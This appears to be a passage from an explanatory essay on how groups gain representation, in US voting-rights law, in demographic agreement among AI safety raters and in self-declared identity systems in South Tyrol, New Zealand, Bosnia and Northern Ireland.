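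The rule against using race in illustrative maps is another obstacle. Kagan found it unclear what "using" race means, since the purpose of such a map is to show that a majority-black district is possible. One reading would let plaintiffs generate thousands of maps by computer without racial data, then check whether any contain such a district. The majority gave a similar example of strong evidence, where a state's own criteria produce many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason. This approach is likely to work best where a minority is so concentrated that ordinary, compact districts include it anyway.

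Kagan predicted that Louisiana could now also break up its older majority-black district, which dates from 1983, by announcing that it wanted an all-Republican delegation. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) that, by 14 May 2026, some state legislatures were considering or had already enacted new maps without certain majority-minority districts for that year's congressional elections. It also noted that existing districts drawn to comply with the old test might now face challenges as racial gerrymanders.

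### What is left once party is taken out

Controlling for party makes sense if the question is why a legislature drew a map the way it did. A mapmaker who wants to weaken a party will spread its supporters across districts whatever their race, so a racial pattern in the map is poor evidence of a racial motive.

It makes much less sense as a way to find out whether a group has a shared political interest. Suppose the 270 black members of Party X joined because of its record on civil rights. They then express their common interest by voting with their party, so removing the effect of party membership removes the cohesion the test was supposed to detect. Kagan made this objection when she wrote that plaintiffs must now prove polarised preferences after taking polarised preferences out of the calculation.

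Party membership could also reflect something other than race. If the 270 joined because they have low incomes, and white people with low incomes joined at the same rate, the county is divided by class. The table would look the same in either case. A gap of zero within each party therefore shows only that black voters and white members of their party vote the same way, and black voters may still have a common interest of their own.

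Only disagreement within parties remains, and it may show up in primaries or in local elections without party labels. Under this narrow definition of cohesion, black voters who persuade every white member of Party X to support their preferred candidates lose their evidence of racial bloc voting, even if those candidates never win. Disagreement within parties is also harder to measure, because an analyst who could barely use precinct totals to estimate how two racial groups voted must now account for party within each group.

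A proportional election would make most of this unnecessary. With five seats the Hare quota is 200, so the 480 supporters of Party X could claim two seats whatever their reasons for voting together. The 270 black voters among them are enough to fill one quota by themselves. Under winner-take-all rules, the other 520 voters win all five seats, and American law offers a remedy only if race explains the votes. Courts therefore have to ask whether the explanation is race or party.

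### Whether two minorities can count as one

Galveston County in Texas elects four commissioners from separate districts. Its voting-age citizens are 58 per cent white, 22.5 per cent Hispanic and 12.5 per cent black. From 1991 to 2021, black and Hispanic residents together formed a majority in one district. The commissioners then adopted a map that gave that district the smallest minority share of the four.

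Neither group could challenge the map alone. Each district holds about a quarter of the county's population, so a majority in one district is just over 12.5 per cent of the county. Even if every black voter lived in the same district, they would make up only about half of it. The Hispanic population is large enough but is spread evenly across the county. The groups could meet the size requirement only by combining their numbers in what lawyers call a coalition claim.

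*Campos v. City of Baytown* (1988) allowed such claims in Texas if the evidence showed that the two groups voted together. The trial judge in Galveston followed it and found that the new map diluted their votes. In *Petteway v. Galveston County* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overruled *Campos* by 12 votes to 6. Judge Edith Jones reasoned that Section 2 protects members of "a class", in the singular, and that a class is defined by the race, colour or language-minority status its members share. She also pointed to a 2009 Supreme Court decision that rejected claims by minorities too small to form a majority in a district.

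According to a summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, the dissenting judges thought the Act's text plainly allowed coalition claims when read with its purpose of ending racial discrimination in voting.

Under *Campos*, people from different racial or language categories could count as one group if they voted together, but under *Petteway* they cannot. Congress defined the protected language minorities in 1975 to include Asian Americans and people "of Spanish heritage", and each label covers people from many countries. A Cuban American and a Mexican American can therefore count towards the same majority without first proving that they vote alike, while a black voter and a Hispanic voter cannot, even if they always support the same candidates.

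Other appeals courts have disagreed about coalition claims. As the Fifth Circuit noted, the Eleventh Circuit accepted them in principle in 1990, the Sixth rejected them in 1996, and the Supreme Court had twice declined to settle the matter. *Callais* concerned only black voters and did not settle it either, but it makes coalition claims harder to win even where courts still allow them. Two minorities that vote together often do so by supporting the same party, and they would now have to show that something besides party unites them.

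## How far demographic groups agree when rating AI outputs

American courts have to use precinct totals to estimate how a racial group voted, but AI developers often have better evidence. Many datasets record each rater's judgments along with their age, sex and race, so researchers can check directly whether young raters, for example, agree with one another more than with everyone else.

### Agreement inside a group and across its boundary

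Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, set out a method for this that later studies have reused. It starts from pairs of raters who judged the same items. In-group agreement covers pairs in which both raters belong to the group, and cross-group agreement covers pairs with one member and one outsider. Both have the same form:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

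A score of 1 means that the paired raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce. For pairs inside a group, this is Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of reliability. The group association index (GAI) compares the two scores:

GAI = in-group agreement ÷ cross-group agreement

If the index is 1, belonging to the group makes no difference to how well two raters agree. Above 1, members agree more with one another than with outsiders, and below 1 they agree less. Prabhakaran and colleagues use "cohesion" for both agreement among members and agreement with outsiders, but a group can have a high index without being cohesive in the sense used in social choice theory.

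Suppose two young southerners, A and B, and two other raters, C and D, each mark ten of the same 20 chatbot answers as unsafe. If two raters picked their ten at random, they would disagree on ten answers on average.

| Pair | Answers on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| A and B (both young southerners) | 4 |
| C and D (both outsiders) | 6 |
| A and C | 4 |
| A and D | 6 |
| B and C | 6 |
| B and D | 4 |

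In-group agreement for the young southerners is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The four mixed pairs disagree on five answers on average, so cross-group agreement is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, and the index is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. For C and D it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The index of 1.2 reflects a small difference, since the young southerners disagree with each other on four answers in 20 and with outsiders on an average of five.

Chance could produce a gap of that size. To test for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and recalculate the scores. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled score is more extreme than the real one. With four raters, there are six ways to choose which two count as young southerners. Two of the six (A with C, and B with D) give an index of 1.33, so a third of shuffles are more extreme than the real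 result, which is therefore no evidence of a shared view. Researchers who test dozens of groups will also find a few apparent effects by luck, so the paper reports which results remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

### Small gaps on safety, larger ones between regions

The 2023 paper applied the method to two datasets. In the first, 104 American raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving bad answers. In the second, about 4,300 people from eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media comments, with about 24 raters per comment. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) applied the same index to judgments of harm in material that combines text and images.

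| Material | Lowest index for a single category | Highest index for a single category | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 0.87 (Asian) | 1.14 (Latine) | None |
| Offensive comments | 0.85 (aged 30 to 50) | 1.36 (Sub-Saharan Africa) | Two age groups and three regions |
| Text and images | 0.97 (Generation X) | 1.12 (Black) | Black raters |

The table leaves out the 41 people who rated offensive comments and gave their gender as neither man nor woman. Their index was 2.17, but in a group this small, few pairs can have judged the same comments.

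The researchers learned little about chatbot safety ratings from a rater's age, gender or race alone, although race and gender together gave clearer results. Women, white raters and Asian raters had an index below 1, which suggests that each category contained people who had more in common with raters outside it. Region mattered more in ratings of offensive comments. The three regions that passed the corrected test were Sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe.

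Even among North Americans, agreement was low in absolute terms. They scored 0.143 with one another and 0.110 with outsiders, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Other measures in the paper, such as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, showed much higher agreement. A developer should therefore look at the in-group and out-group scores as well as the index calculated from them.

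Later results for single categories remain close to 1. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, reports 1.03 for Generation Z as a whole and higher figures after splitting it by ethnicity. Groups with distinctive views may also be the ones models serve badly. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that four language models all diverged systematically from raters in Sub-Saharan Africa when classifying harmful content.

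### Predicting one person's ratings

A more demanding test is whether a rater's category helps predict how she will rate something new. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared demographics with value profiles, which are written descriptions of the values that seem to guide someone's ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. One language model writes the profile from some of the rater's past judgments. A second model uses the profile to estimate how likely she is to give a new item each possible rating.

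To measure how much the profile helps, Sorensen and colleagues train the second model once with information about the raters and once without it. They then test both versions on people whose ratings were not in the training data. If a model gave a probability of p to the rating that the person actually chose, its loss is −log p. The usable information is the fall in loss:

usable information = average loss without information about the rater − average loss with it

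Suppose the model gives the correct rating a probability of 0.5 when it has no information about the rater, 0.8 when it has her profile and 0.9 when it has her past ratings. The log losses are 1, 0.32 and 0.15 bits. The profile reduces the loss by 0.68 bits and the past ratings reduce it by 0.85, so the profile preserves 80 per cent of the predictive information in the past ratings.

In the four largest datasets, value profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70 per cent of the information. Demographics generally improved predictions only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions on public issues, where demographics predicted answers better than value profiles did. But OpinionQA's demographics include political affiliation, which is much closer to a statement of preferences than age or race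 is, so this result does little to support using demographic groups in the usual sense.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters, each with one shared profile. In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of people who called themselves conservative, and another mostly of people who called themselves liberal, although the method had no access to those labels. In a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for toxicity, two clusters that differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxic language preserved 60 per cent of the usable information. When the researchers used four clusters, each had almost the same mix of people from every demographic category.

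The comparison somewhat favours value profiles, because they are derived from the same kind of judgment they are used to predict. The toxicity dataset also had only 160 raters, and the researchers used half of them for training, so a model had just 80 people from whom to learn how five demographic attributes relate to ratings. The results are good evidence that developers should use people's past ratings when they have them, but weaker evidence that demographics contain no useful information.

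*Beyond Demographics* (2025) similarly reports that training language models on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, but training on each person's own ratings improved predictions by a relatively large margin.

### Strict and lenient raters

Raters can also be grouped by how they rate. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. A clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups based on how often they flagged tweets as sexist, how often they agreed with the majority and how evenly they divided their answers between yes and no.

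| Cluster | Raters | Average share of tweets flagged as sexist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 22% |
| 2 | 224 | 44% |
| 3 | 49 | 64% |

Cluster membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The strongest association, with ethnicity, was 0.13 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

This is a real gap between behaviour and demographics, but the clusters mostly reflect how often people flag tweets and much less which tweets they flag. If men and women each flagged 44 per cent of tweets but often chose different ones, they could easily land in the same cluster. Each group of six raters also had its own set of about 57 tweets, so a rater could look strict because her set contained more sexist tweets. The demographic tests covered only the English raters. For the Spanish tweets, a standard statistical criterion favoured two clusters, but the researchers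 chose three to keep strict and lenient raters apart.

Training a model to represent a cluster can also exaggerate how that cluster differs from the others. The researchers trained one model for each of the three clusters. When the final stage of training used only tweets on which the clusters disagreed, the model for the most lenient cluster flagged 1.5 per cent of test tweets and the model for the strictest flagged 95 per cent. When it also included tweets on which they agreed, the figures were 23 and 55 per cent. The three models then decided by majority vote, with one vote each. Cluster 2 had more than four times as many raters as cluster 3, so the method includes different perspectives but does not give them influence in proportion to their size.

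### Where the figure of 8 per cent comes from

The 2026 study cites an earlier finding that demographics explain roughly 8 per cent of the variance in sexism ratings. The figure comes from Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), who used the same collection of tweets in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. They fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of the tweet, the individual rater, the language and the rater's demographics. They report that 92 per cent of the variance came from differences between tweets, with a small contribution from language. In the abstract they attribute the other 8 per cent to demographics, but in the results section they attribute it to demographics and residual error together.

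Even the second description may overstate the role of demographics. The model's estimated variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual raters and 0.30 for language, which add up to 39.56. A logistic model of this kind also assumes a fixed noise variance of π²/3, about 3.29, which brings the total variance to 42.85. The three estimated variances make up 92.3 per cent of that total, the same figure as in the paper. The remaining 8 per cent therefore seems to be noise, with demographics left out of the calculation. Tweets account for about 79 per cent of the total variance and differences between individual raters for about 13 per cent.

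So the 8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how much demographics matter, and could be too high or too low. Some of the demographic effects in the same model are large. With other attributes held equal, the odds that a rater in Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those for a rater in Europe, and the odds for Black raters were 5.5 times those for white raters. Combined, these effects put the odds for a Black rater in Africa at about 0.3 times those for a white rater in Europe. If most of the Black raters lived in Africa, the model would have had little data to separate the effect of race from that of region.

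### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

A developer who has no raters from a group might ask a language model to answer as one of its members. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 models with published weights. The models judged how polite workplace emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were, each on a five-point scale. For every item, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five points with the spread of ratings from real members of the group:

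match = 1 − (average number of steps the probability must move ÷ 4)

Averages can hide disagreement, so it matters to compare the whole spread of ratings. Four men and four women rated one comment about abortion laws, and both groups had the same average. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest.

When the prompt described no demographic group, the models matched white and college-educated raters best, and men and women about equally well. In base models, which have learned only to continue text, adding a group's description to the prompt improved the match for every group. In models further trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, it improved the match for white raters and men but worsened it for Black raters, Asian raters and women.

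The prompts thus tended to help groups that the models already matched and to harm the others. There were exceptions: the match improved for raters with only a high-school education, although it had started out poorer, and worsened for women, who had started level with men. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where the score for Black raters fell by 0.074, a drop comparable to moving 30 per cent of the model's probability one step in the wrong direction.

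Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the harm to stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but prompting a model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, yet prompting a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. On politeness, the prompts left no minority group worse off, partly because the models had rated the emails too low without them and the prompts raised ratings for nearly everyone.

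These errors are evidence about the models, not about how far the groups agree. But they mean a developer who has failed to recruit young southerners cannot safely prompt a model to stand in for them.

### Variation inside countries

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers selected some of the answers to reflect opposing values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic and physical security versus self-expression.

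These two contrasts divide people into four types. Most scores were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each type. A traditionally minded person in France may therefore prefer the same answers as one in India, while disagreeing with many other people in France. Countries can still differ in how common each type is, but a single national average would represent many people poorly.

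The survey also shows how the choice of answers can hide differences between groups. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts in English to 21 language models, almost every model favoured secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. If developers collect ratings on such similar answers, traditional and secular raters have little chance to disagree, and a researcher could find little difference between groups that want different things.

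Asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values made the sets of answers more varied, and the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. The researchers used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare their preferences on the same question.

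### Poor stand-ins can still have a claim

This is a good reason not to use a rater's category as a substitute for her opinions. In the earlier weighting example, each of ten young southern raters was counted four times. If young southerners agree with one another only slightly more than with other people, that weighting mostly magnifies ten individual opinions. A developer who has each person's past ratings will usually learn more from them than from the person's category.

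Young southerners may still have a claim to be among the raters, because two groups can differ little overall and still disagree sharply on one topic. Suppose young southerners and everyone else judge 100 answers, five of them about flood insurance. In both groups, 40 per cent of people flag each of the other 95 answers as bad. But 90 per cent of young southerners flag each insurance answer, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Over the whole set, young southerners flag 42.5 per cent of answers and other people 38.5 per cent, a gap of only four points. Yet if young southerners are a minority of the raters, they are outvoted on all five insurance answers.

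Value profiles or behavioural clusters might identify people who live on a flood plain without demographic data, but only if the developer had included enough questions about flooding. A rater who lives there could point out that questions are missing, so there would still be a reason to include her even if her age and region predicted none of her other ratings.

When a developer compares many demographic groups on many questions, some gaps in ratings will appear by chance, so the developer should check whether a large gap on a few questions reappears among new raters. If young southerners, for example, again differ from other raters on answers about flood insurance, that justifies giving them more influence over those answers, but not over whether the model uses emojis.

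## Groups defined by self-declared identity

In the approaches described so far, someone else decides whether the southern-young are a group, by reading their ballots, listing categories or comparing their ratings. The southern-young could also declare themselves a group. How much influence this gives them depends on what the rules let them declare.

The main distinction comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart's work on consociational democracy, in which the large communities of a divided society share power. He distinguished pre-determination, where a constitution or law names the groups in advance, from self-determination, where groups form by putting up candidate lists and winning votes, usually in a proportional election. Stojanović (2018) reports in *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes* that Lijphart found seven advantages in self-determination and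 only one genuine drawback, that it rules out giving a minority more seats than its size would earn.

Pre-determined systems often rely partly on self-declaration too, with the law naming the groups and people choosing which one they belong to.

### From ticking a box to founding a list

A person who ticks a box on an official form can choose a group only from those listed. If the organisers of the 100-person election offer the boxes "northern" and "southern", the southern-young can declare themselves southern. That puts them in a group of 40 people, half of them from bloc A, with two quotas. A blank line would let them write in "young southerner", but someone would still have to decide how many people must use a new name before it counts.

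Founding a list gives them the most control. Suppose d1, d2, d3 and d4 share one list, and blocs A and B each have their own. The D'Hondt method divides each list's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the five largest results each win a seat.

| List | Votes ÷ 1 | Votes ÷ 2 | Votes ÷ 3 | Votes ÷ 4 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| Bloc B | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 5 | 1 |
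| Southern-young | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 5 | 1 |

The southern-young win the fifth seat although nobody reserved it for them and they still favour four different candidates. They only had to agree to share a list and accept whichever of the four took its seat. That is less agreement than a cohesive group needs, but the 15 members whose own candidate loses still make a real concession.

Such a group otherwise resembles a preference group, because people join it by voting, as in Hare's voluntary constituencies. The group therefore includes an old northerner who votes for the list but not a young southerner who votes for bloc A.

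Elections to the Brussels regional parliament rely only partly on self-declared identity. Stojanović explains that each voter may choose either French-speaking or Dutch-speaking lists, but must keep to one language for the whole ballot, so voters again declare their group by voting. But the law names the two groups in advance and gives French-speaking lists 72 of the 89 seats and Dutch-speaking lists 17, so Dutch-speaking lists would still win 17 seats if twice as many people voted for them.

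### Declaring a language group in South Tyrol

The Italian province of South Tyrol shares out public jobs among German, Italian and Ladin speakers (Ladin is a Romance language of the Alps). Stojanović describes how the system has worked since a reform in 2005:

1. In the census, residents anonymously declare a language group. The totals set each group's share.
2. Anyone who wants to benefit from the quotas also files a personal declaration under her own name. She can declare that she belongs to one of the three groups or, if none of them fits, merely that she affiliates with one.
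3. The province distributes posts according to the census shares.

In 2011 the shares were 69.4 per cent German, 26.1 per cent Italian and 4.5 per cent Ladin, so 1,000 posts would divide into 694, 261 and 45. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, so no posts are left for any other group.

A personal declaration takes effect after 18 months. The person who made it may change it after five years, but the change takes effect two years later. These delays presumably discourage people from switching groups to get a particular job.

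Before 2005, officials used a single census form both to count the groups and to record which group each person belonged to. They kept the answers in a register with people's names, and people could not change their answers until the next census ten years later. Alex Langer, who led a movement of "ethnic objectors" against this census, lost his teaching post in 1981. He later won a seat in the European Parliament, but in 1995 he could not stand for mayor of Bolzano, the provincial capital, because he had refused to declare a group. Four years later Italy's highest court ruled that people who refused to declare a group could still stand for election. The ruling bound only the parties to that case, so the general rule remained in force.

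Separating the two declarations was an improvement, because the province can measure the size of each group without recording everyone's identity. The option to affiliate with a group also spares people from claiming an identity they don't have. But it means a post reserved for Ladins can go to someone who does not consider herself Ladin. Stojanović cites legal scholars who disagree about whether this arrangement is enough. Francesco Palermo thinks it reduces but does not eliminate the risk of a successful discrimination claim, while Stefan Graziadei thinks it is fair enough to be a model for Bosnia.

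### New Zealand's two electoral rolls

In New Zealand, people of Māori descent choose whether to vote as part of a separate Māori electorate, and their choices help to determine how many seats it has. Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867 and kept that number for more than a century, whatever the size of the Māori population. The Electoral Act 1993 replaced the fixed number with a calculation:

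1. When people enrol, they state whether they are of Māori descent. Those who are can join either the Māori roll or the general roll, and nobody has to prove her ancestry.
2. Officials work out what share of enrolled Māori are on the Māori roll. They apply this share to everyone of Māori descent, including children, to get the Māori electoral population.
3. They divide the result by the average population of a general electorate in the South Island, which always has 16 of them. The answer, rounded to the nearest whole number, is the number of Māori seats.

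Suppose 900,000 people are of Māori descent and the average South Island electorate has 70,000 people. If half of enrolled Māori choose the Māori roll, the Māori electoral population is 450,000. Dividing by 70,000 gives 6.4, so there are six Māori seats. If 60 per cent choose it, the population is 540,000, which gives 7.7, or eight seats. This example ignores the slight effect of these choices on the South Island average. The actual number of Māori seats rose to five in 1996 and has been seven since 2002.

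Since 2023 voters have been able to change rolls at any time except in the months before an election. Choosing the Māori roll does not give anyone an extra vote. Voters on either roll also vote for a party, and these party votes largely decide how many seats each party gets in parliament.

The main strength of this system is that voters state their identity and choose their form of representation separately. Someone can say that she is Māori and still prefer the general roll, so the number of seats reflects how many people want separate representation. A similar system for the southern-young would ease the problem of people who prefer another label. If 12 of the 20 joined a southern-young roll, they would have 0.6 of a quota, which rounds up to one seat. The other eight would vote with everyone else. But the law would have to create that roll first. New Zealanders without Māori ancestry cannot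 start a third roll, however many would join it.

### Bosnia's three constituent peoples

Bosnia and Herzegovina leaves ethnic identity entirely to the individual but reserves its highest offices for people who identify as Bosniac, Croat or Serb. Its constitution, part of the Dayton Agreement that ended the war there in 1995, names these three groups as "constituent peoples". The second chamber of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five delegates from each people, and the presidency has one member from each. In both bodies, the Bosniac and Croat members come from one of the country's two main parts, the Federation, and the Serb members come from the other, Republika Srpska.

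Two prominent citizens, Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, complained that they could not stand for either body. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), noted that people in the former Yugoslavia had always classified their own ethnicity, without having to speak a certain language, practise a certain religion or be accepted by other members of the group. It added that the constitution appeared to rely on this practice continuing.

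As Stojanović points out, someone outside the three peoples could therefore become eligible simply by declaring herself a member of one of them for that purpose. Sejdić and Finci were ineligible because they would not do so. Being free to choose among the three identities gave them little autonomy because none of the three described them.

The judges accepted that the rules had once served the aim of restoring peace, because the ceasefire was fragile and depended on the consent of all three peoples. But a difference in treatment based on ethnicity needs a very strong justification, and by 2009 the judges no longer found one. Bosnia had unified its armed forces, amended its constitution and promised to bring its election law into line with European standards. Other forms of power-sharing would not completely exclude everyone else. The judges found discrimination by 14 votes to 3 for the House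 of Peoples and by 16 to 1 for the presidency, but they did not require Bosnia to give up power-sharing.

The same court later applied this reasoning to people excluded for other reasons. In 2014 it ruled in favour of Azra Zornić, who declared herself simply a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2016 it ruled for Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniac living in Republika Srpska. He belonged to a constituent people but could not stand for the presidency from that part of the country.

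### A complaint from a voter

Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser who lived in Sarajevo, challenged the same rules as a voter. He wanted to vote for the candidates who best matched his political views, whatever their ethnicity or place of residence. In effect, he was asking for a system based on preferences instead of declared identity.

In August 2023 a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled 6 to 1 that the ethnic and territorial rules for both bodies were discriminatory. The government referred the case to the Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, which declared the complaint inadmissible in *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). It held that Kovačević had not shown that the rules affected him directly and personally, so he did not count as a victim of discrimination.

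Kovačević compared himself with voters in Republika Srpska, who could help choose Serb members although he could not. The Grand Chamber reasoned that those voters were equally unable to help choose members from the Federation. He also argued that the rules restricted every voter in the country, which counted against him because a discrimination claim must show that the rules treat someone else better. The Grand Chamber thought the chamber's approach would let practically any voter challenge an electoral system in the abstract.

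Kovačević's own identity also became an issue, though he considered it irrelevant and had not told the court what it was. The government produced a page from the website of the Sarajevo City Council, where he had once been a councillor, that listed him as a Croat. In June 2024 the council removed the entry at his request, and six days later he sent the court a printout with the field blank. The Grand Chamber considered this deceptive. Based on this and his offensive remarks about the court's then president and others, it separately found that he had abused the right to bring a case.

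The Grand Chamber repeated that the rules on who may stand are discriminatory, and noted with regret that Bosnia had still not carried out the earlier judgments. It did not hold that the voting rules were fair, but its decision makes it easier for an excluded candidate to challenge such a system than for a voter who objects to ethnic representation altogether. That seems odd, since a rule that keeps Roma candidates off the ballot also stops other people from voting for them.

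### Whether candidates or voters declare

Bosnian candidates must declare an identity, but voters need not. Any voter in the Federation may choose either a Bosniac or a Croat member of the presidency. According to the 2013 census figures in the European Court of Human Rights judgment, the Federation's population was 70.4 per cent Bosniac and 22.4 per cent Croat. If voters were split in the same proportions, a third of the Bosniacs (23.5 per cent of the total) could outvote all the Croats in the contest for the Croat seat.

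Bogaards, in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism*, describes the same problem in Lebanon, where the law divides parliamentary seats among religious communities. If a district has two seats reserved for Maronite Christians and most of its voters are Maronite, they will elect the Maronites their community wants. If parliament merges it into a larger district with a Muslim majority, the seats remain Maronite but Muslim voters will probably decide who fills them. Lebanon's communities are not self-declared groups, since official documents record each citizen's religion, but this effect does not depend on how people became members.

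In New Zealand, by contrast, voters in Māori electorates must declare that they are of Māori descent, but candidates need not be Māori. A group that elects its own representative can hold her to account even if she is an outsider. If the rule only requires the winner to identify as a member of the group, the group may get a representative it voted against. A separate roll would therefore usually help the southern-young more than requiring one winner to call herself a young southerner.

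### People who fit no listed group

Stojanović compares six places that share power among named groups: Belgium, Bosnia, Burundi, Lebanon, Northern Ireland and South Tyrol. All six have people outside the main groups, whom he calls Others. Some belong to smaller ethnic communities, such as Bosnian Roma. Some have parents from two groups, came from abroad or reject ethnic categories on principle. In Burundi, where ethnicity passes through the father, people who don't know their father's identity may be unable to show that they belong to any group.

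The 2013 Bosnian census counted 130,054 such people, or 3.7 per cent of the population. Among them were 37,110 who called themselves Bosnian, 27,055 who made no declaration, 12,583 Roma, 274 Jews and 55 who declared themselves extraterrestrials.

These people have little in common except that the list leaves them out. A residual category can end their exclusion from office without giving any of them a group of their own. A seat reserved for Others would clearly improve on the present rules by letting someone like Sejdić stand without claiming another identity. But it would not necessarily represent Roma, because people who reject ethnic labels could easily outvote them.

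After an election, each member of the Northern Ireland Assembly registers as unionist, nationalist or other. In 2017 there were 40 unionists, 39 nationalists and 11 Others. Others have less power over certain key decisions, which need either a majority of the Assembly that includes majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60 per cent of all members with at least 40 per cent of each of those two groups.

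Suppose all the unionists, all the Others and 15 nationalists support a measure. It has 66 of the 90 votes, but fails because 15 is only 38 per cent of the nationalists, and 40 per cent is required. If one of the Others had registered as a nationalist, the measure would have had the support of 16 of 40 nationalists and would have passed. The same member's vote can decide the outcome or make no difference, depending on her label. This gives voters a reason to prefer candidates who register as unionist or nationalist.

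In a 2014 survey that Stojanović cites, 40 per cent of people in Northern Ireland called themselves neither unionist nor nationalist. Yet members designated as Other held only 12 per cent of the Assembly's seats in 2017. The voting rules and differences in turnout may explain part of this gap, and many people who reject both labels may still vote for unionist or nationalist parties. The number of people who choose a label in a survey is a poor guide to how many will vote on the basis of it.

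### What a declaration is worth

The strongest reason to let people declare their own identity is that otherwise someone else will do it for them. Lijphart noted that pre-determining groups usually means assigning individuals to them, and that those individuals may well object to the labels. A system in which any group can put up a list avoids this and is also open to groups that lawmakers overlooked. The Ganwa of Burundi, who trace their descent from its former royal families, protested when the new constitution left them out of its ethnic quotas. Under a list system, a group with enough votes can win seats without a constitutional amendment. Lijphart added that such a system gives an equal chance to people who do not want politics organised around communities at all.

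These advantages belong mainly to lists that anyone can found. They apply much less to official categories, where people who fit none must misdescribe themselves or go without representation.

Self-declaration also makes anyone's sincerity difficult to question. In a separate opinion in the 2009 case, Judge Ljiljana Mijović described ethnic affiliation in Bosnia as subjective and political, with no objective test for it. The lack of a test protects people from intrusive checks on their ancestry, but it makes a group vulnerable to false or strategic declarations.

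People also do not always declare an identity freely. Langer lost his job for refusing to declare one. One of Stojanović's informants told him that in Burundi whole villages know everyone's ethnicity, so a person who declared a different one would face her neighbours' disapproval. South Tyrol's anonymous census form reduces this pressure, although people who want a post still have to give their names.

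People who declare the same identity may agree on very little. If all 20 southern-young signed a register, they would still support four different candidates. But their signatures would provide evidence, unavailable from census data, that they want representation as young southerners. That evidence would help them meet Mansbridge's test for special measures, which depends partly on how a group's members see themselves.

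### The boxes in a rater survey

AI developers usually learn about raters' identities from a questionnaire. Each rater places herself in a category, so the data look self-declared, but the researcher chose the categories. A rater may pick the category she thinks fits best without regarding the other people in it as her group or wanting them to speak for her.

The choice of boxes can change how much her judgments count. In the earlier example, each of the ten young southerners among 200 raters got a weight of 4. Suppose the questionnaire had asked for age but not region, and 80 of the 200 raters were young. Young people make up half the population and 40 per cent of the raters, so every young rater would get a weight of 1.25. The ten southerners would lose more than two-thirds of their influence.

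Surveys also create residual groups like Bosnia's Others. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' data, 41 people gave their gender as neither man nor woman. They may have used several different words for themselves, and a single category does not show whether they see themselves as one group.

A developer could ask raters to describe in their own words which groups they belong to and which of these matter for the task. It could then add a category when enough people gave similar answers. Someone would still have to decide which answers were similar, and small groups would provide too few ratings for reliable comparisons. Open answers would show which people the original categories had missed, so they are probably more useful for revising the questionnaire than for setting weights directly.

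### Extra seats for groups that nobody has named

Pre-determined systems can deliberately give a small group more seats than its share of the population. Burundi's constitution reserves 40 per cent of the main seats in the National Assembly for Tutsi, who by common estimates make up about 14 per cent of the population. Lijphart thought self-determination ruled this out, because the organisers do not know in advance which groups will appear. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* proposes getting round this problem by either capping the seats any party can win, so that the remainder goes to smaller parties, or giving parties fewer seats per vote as they get larger.

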